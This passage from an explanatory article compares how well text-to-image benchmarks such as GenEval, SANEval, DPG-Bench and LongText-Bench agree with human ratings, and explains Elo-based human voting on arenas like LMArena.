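| SANEval | 0.222 | 0.104 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | −0.016 | −0.005 |
| GenEval | −0.030 | −0.027 |

With 500 images, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.045, so the correlations for the two older metrics can't be distinguished from chance. SANEval's correlation of 0.104 is only a little over two standard errors from zero, and its rank correlation of 0.075 isn't statistically significant. The raters agreed closely with one another, so noisy ratings don't explain the weak correlations. In a manual check, 96.6% of the objects SANEval detected were correct, but the check didn't cover objects it missed.

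This test put GenEval at a disadvantage, because GenEval was not designed to check two of the test's five categories, shape and texture. But GenEval does check counting, and its correlation in that category was −0.220.

The choice of images probably also matters. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* reports that, on 800 images from five much older generators, VQAScore with a large Qwen3-VL model had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, and CLIPScore had 0.28. Images that range from very bad to good are easier to rank than images from six strong generators. Pramanik and colleagues didn't compare their metric with a similarity score, so their results don't show that CLIPScore would have done any better.

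### What developers reported in 2026

*i1* lists five benchmarks common in the technical reports of recent generators, and CLIP score isn't one of them. GenEval, DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench test prompt following, while CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench test whether text in the image is correct. *i1* includes GenEval "only for completeness" because of its problems.

The other benchmarks have weaknesses too. DPG-Bench barely separates GPT Image 1 (85.2) from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (84.1), although GPT Image 1 scores far higher on LongText-Bench (0.956 against 0.322). DPG-Bench also ranks Janus-Pro slightly above FLUX.1-dev, and GenEval ranks it far above (0.80 against 0.66), but arena voters in Koo and colleagues' test rated Janus-Pro 343 points below FLUX.1-dev. Voters also judge appearance, so their ratings don't prove that the benchmarks are wrong about alignment.

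Scores also depend on which vision-language model acts as the judge. *i1* couldn't reproduce PRISM-Bench's official results, so it rescored every generator with the same judge. Results from different judges are not comparable, just as scores from different versions of CLIP are not.

Benchmarks for text in images can quickly stop separating strong models. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (October 2026) reports that strong generators all score between 96.05 and 98.85 on LongText-Bench, whose texts average only 120 characters. The MOSS-Image team therefore built a test with texts of about 1,340 characters. On that test, the share of the text that appeared in the image ranged from 11.8% for FLUX.2 to 99.0% for GPT Image 2. Both tests score images with software that reads the text in them, and only the length of the text changed, so easy prompts had caused the near-tie.

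Researchers have begun to use GenEval 2. *EvoGen-Harness* (2026), which improves the instructions and tools around an image generator, reports Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean for individual skills and its geometric mean for overall results.

CLIP similarity is still used to prepare training data. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removes image-text pairs with low CLIP similarity before the first stage of training, much like the filter used to build LAION-5B. The Qwen team uses human votes to compare the finished generator with others. CLIP score is now more common as a measure of results in research that changes an existing generator, such as *LinCa*'s work on speed and Poppi and colleagues' work on safety.

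### Human votes

The Qwen team uses LMArena, a website where visitors see two images made from the same prompt, without the generators' names, and choose the better one. After each vote, a generator's Elo rating R changes to:

R + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. E is the expected result given the two ratings, and K sets how far one vote can move a rating. A generator rated 1,100 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1,000. If K is 32, it gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a loss, so an upset changes the ratings more than an expected result does.

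Human votes avoid both of GenEval's problems. People's judgments don't depend on what a detector learned from COCO, and visitors can write harder prompts as generators improve. But when Liang and colleagues tested human voting for *WeGenBench*, they found three drawbacks: it is expensive, people can favor a striking style at first glance, and a vote doesn't show what was wrong with the losing image. *WeGenBench* instead uses vision-language models with nearly 18,000 yes/no questions about the prompts, and a separate model trained on expert reviews judges each image as a whole.

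Votes can also reflect how a system expands the request, as well as the quality of its generator. In the MOSS-Image team's own blind comparisons on 61 short requests for posters, infographics and user interfaces, MOSS-Image came second to GPT Image 2 when each complete system interpreted the request in its own way. MOSS-Image's generator came first when all the generators got the same detailed prompts, so some of the difference came from how the systems expanded the request.

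Human votes can still reveal differences that automatic benchmarks miss. The *i1* generator scores close to Qwen-Image on most of the five benchmarks, but its developers say its images look noticeably worse. Some new benchmarks therefore use votes as a check. *GenOlympiad* (2026), which tests generators up to GPT-Image 2.5, compares its automatic scores with the generators' ratings on human-vote arenas.
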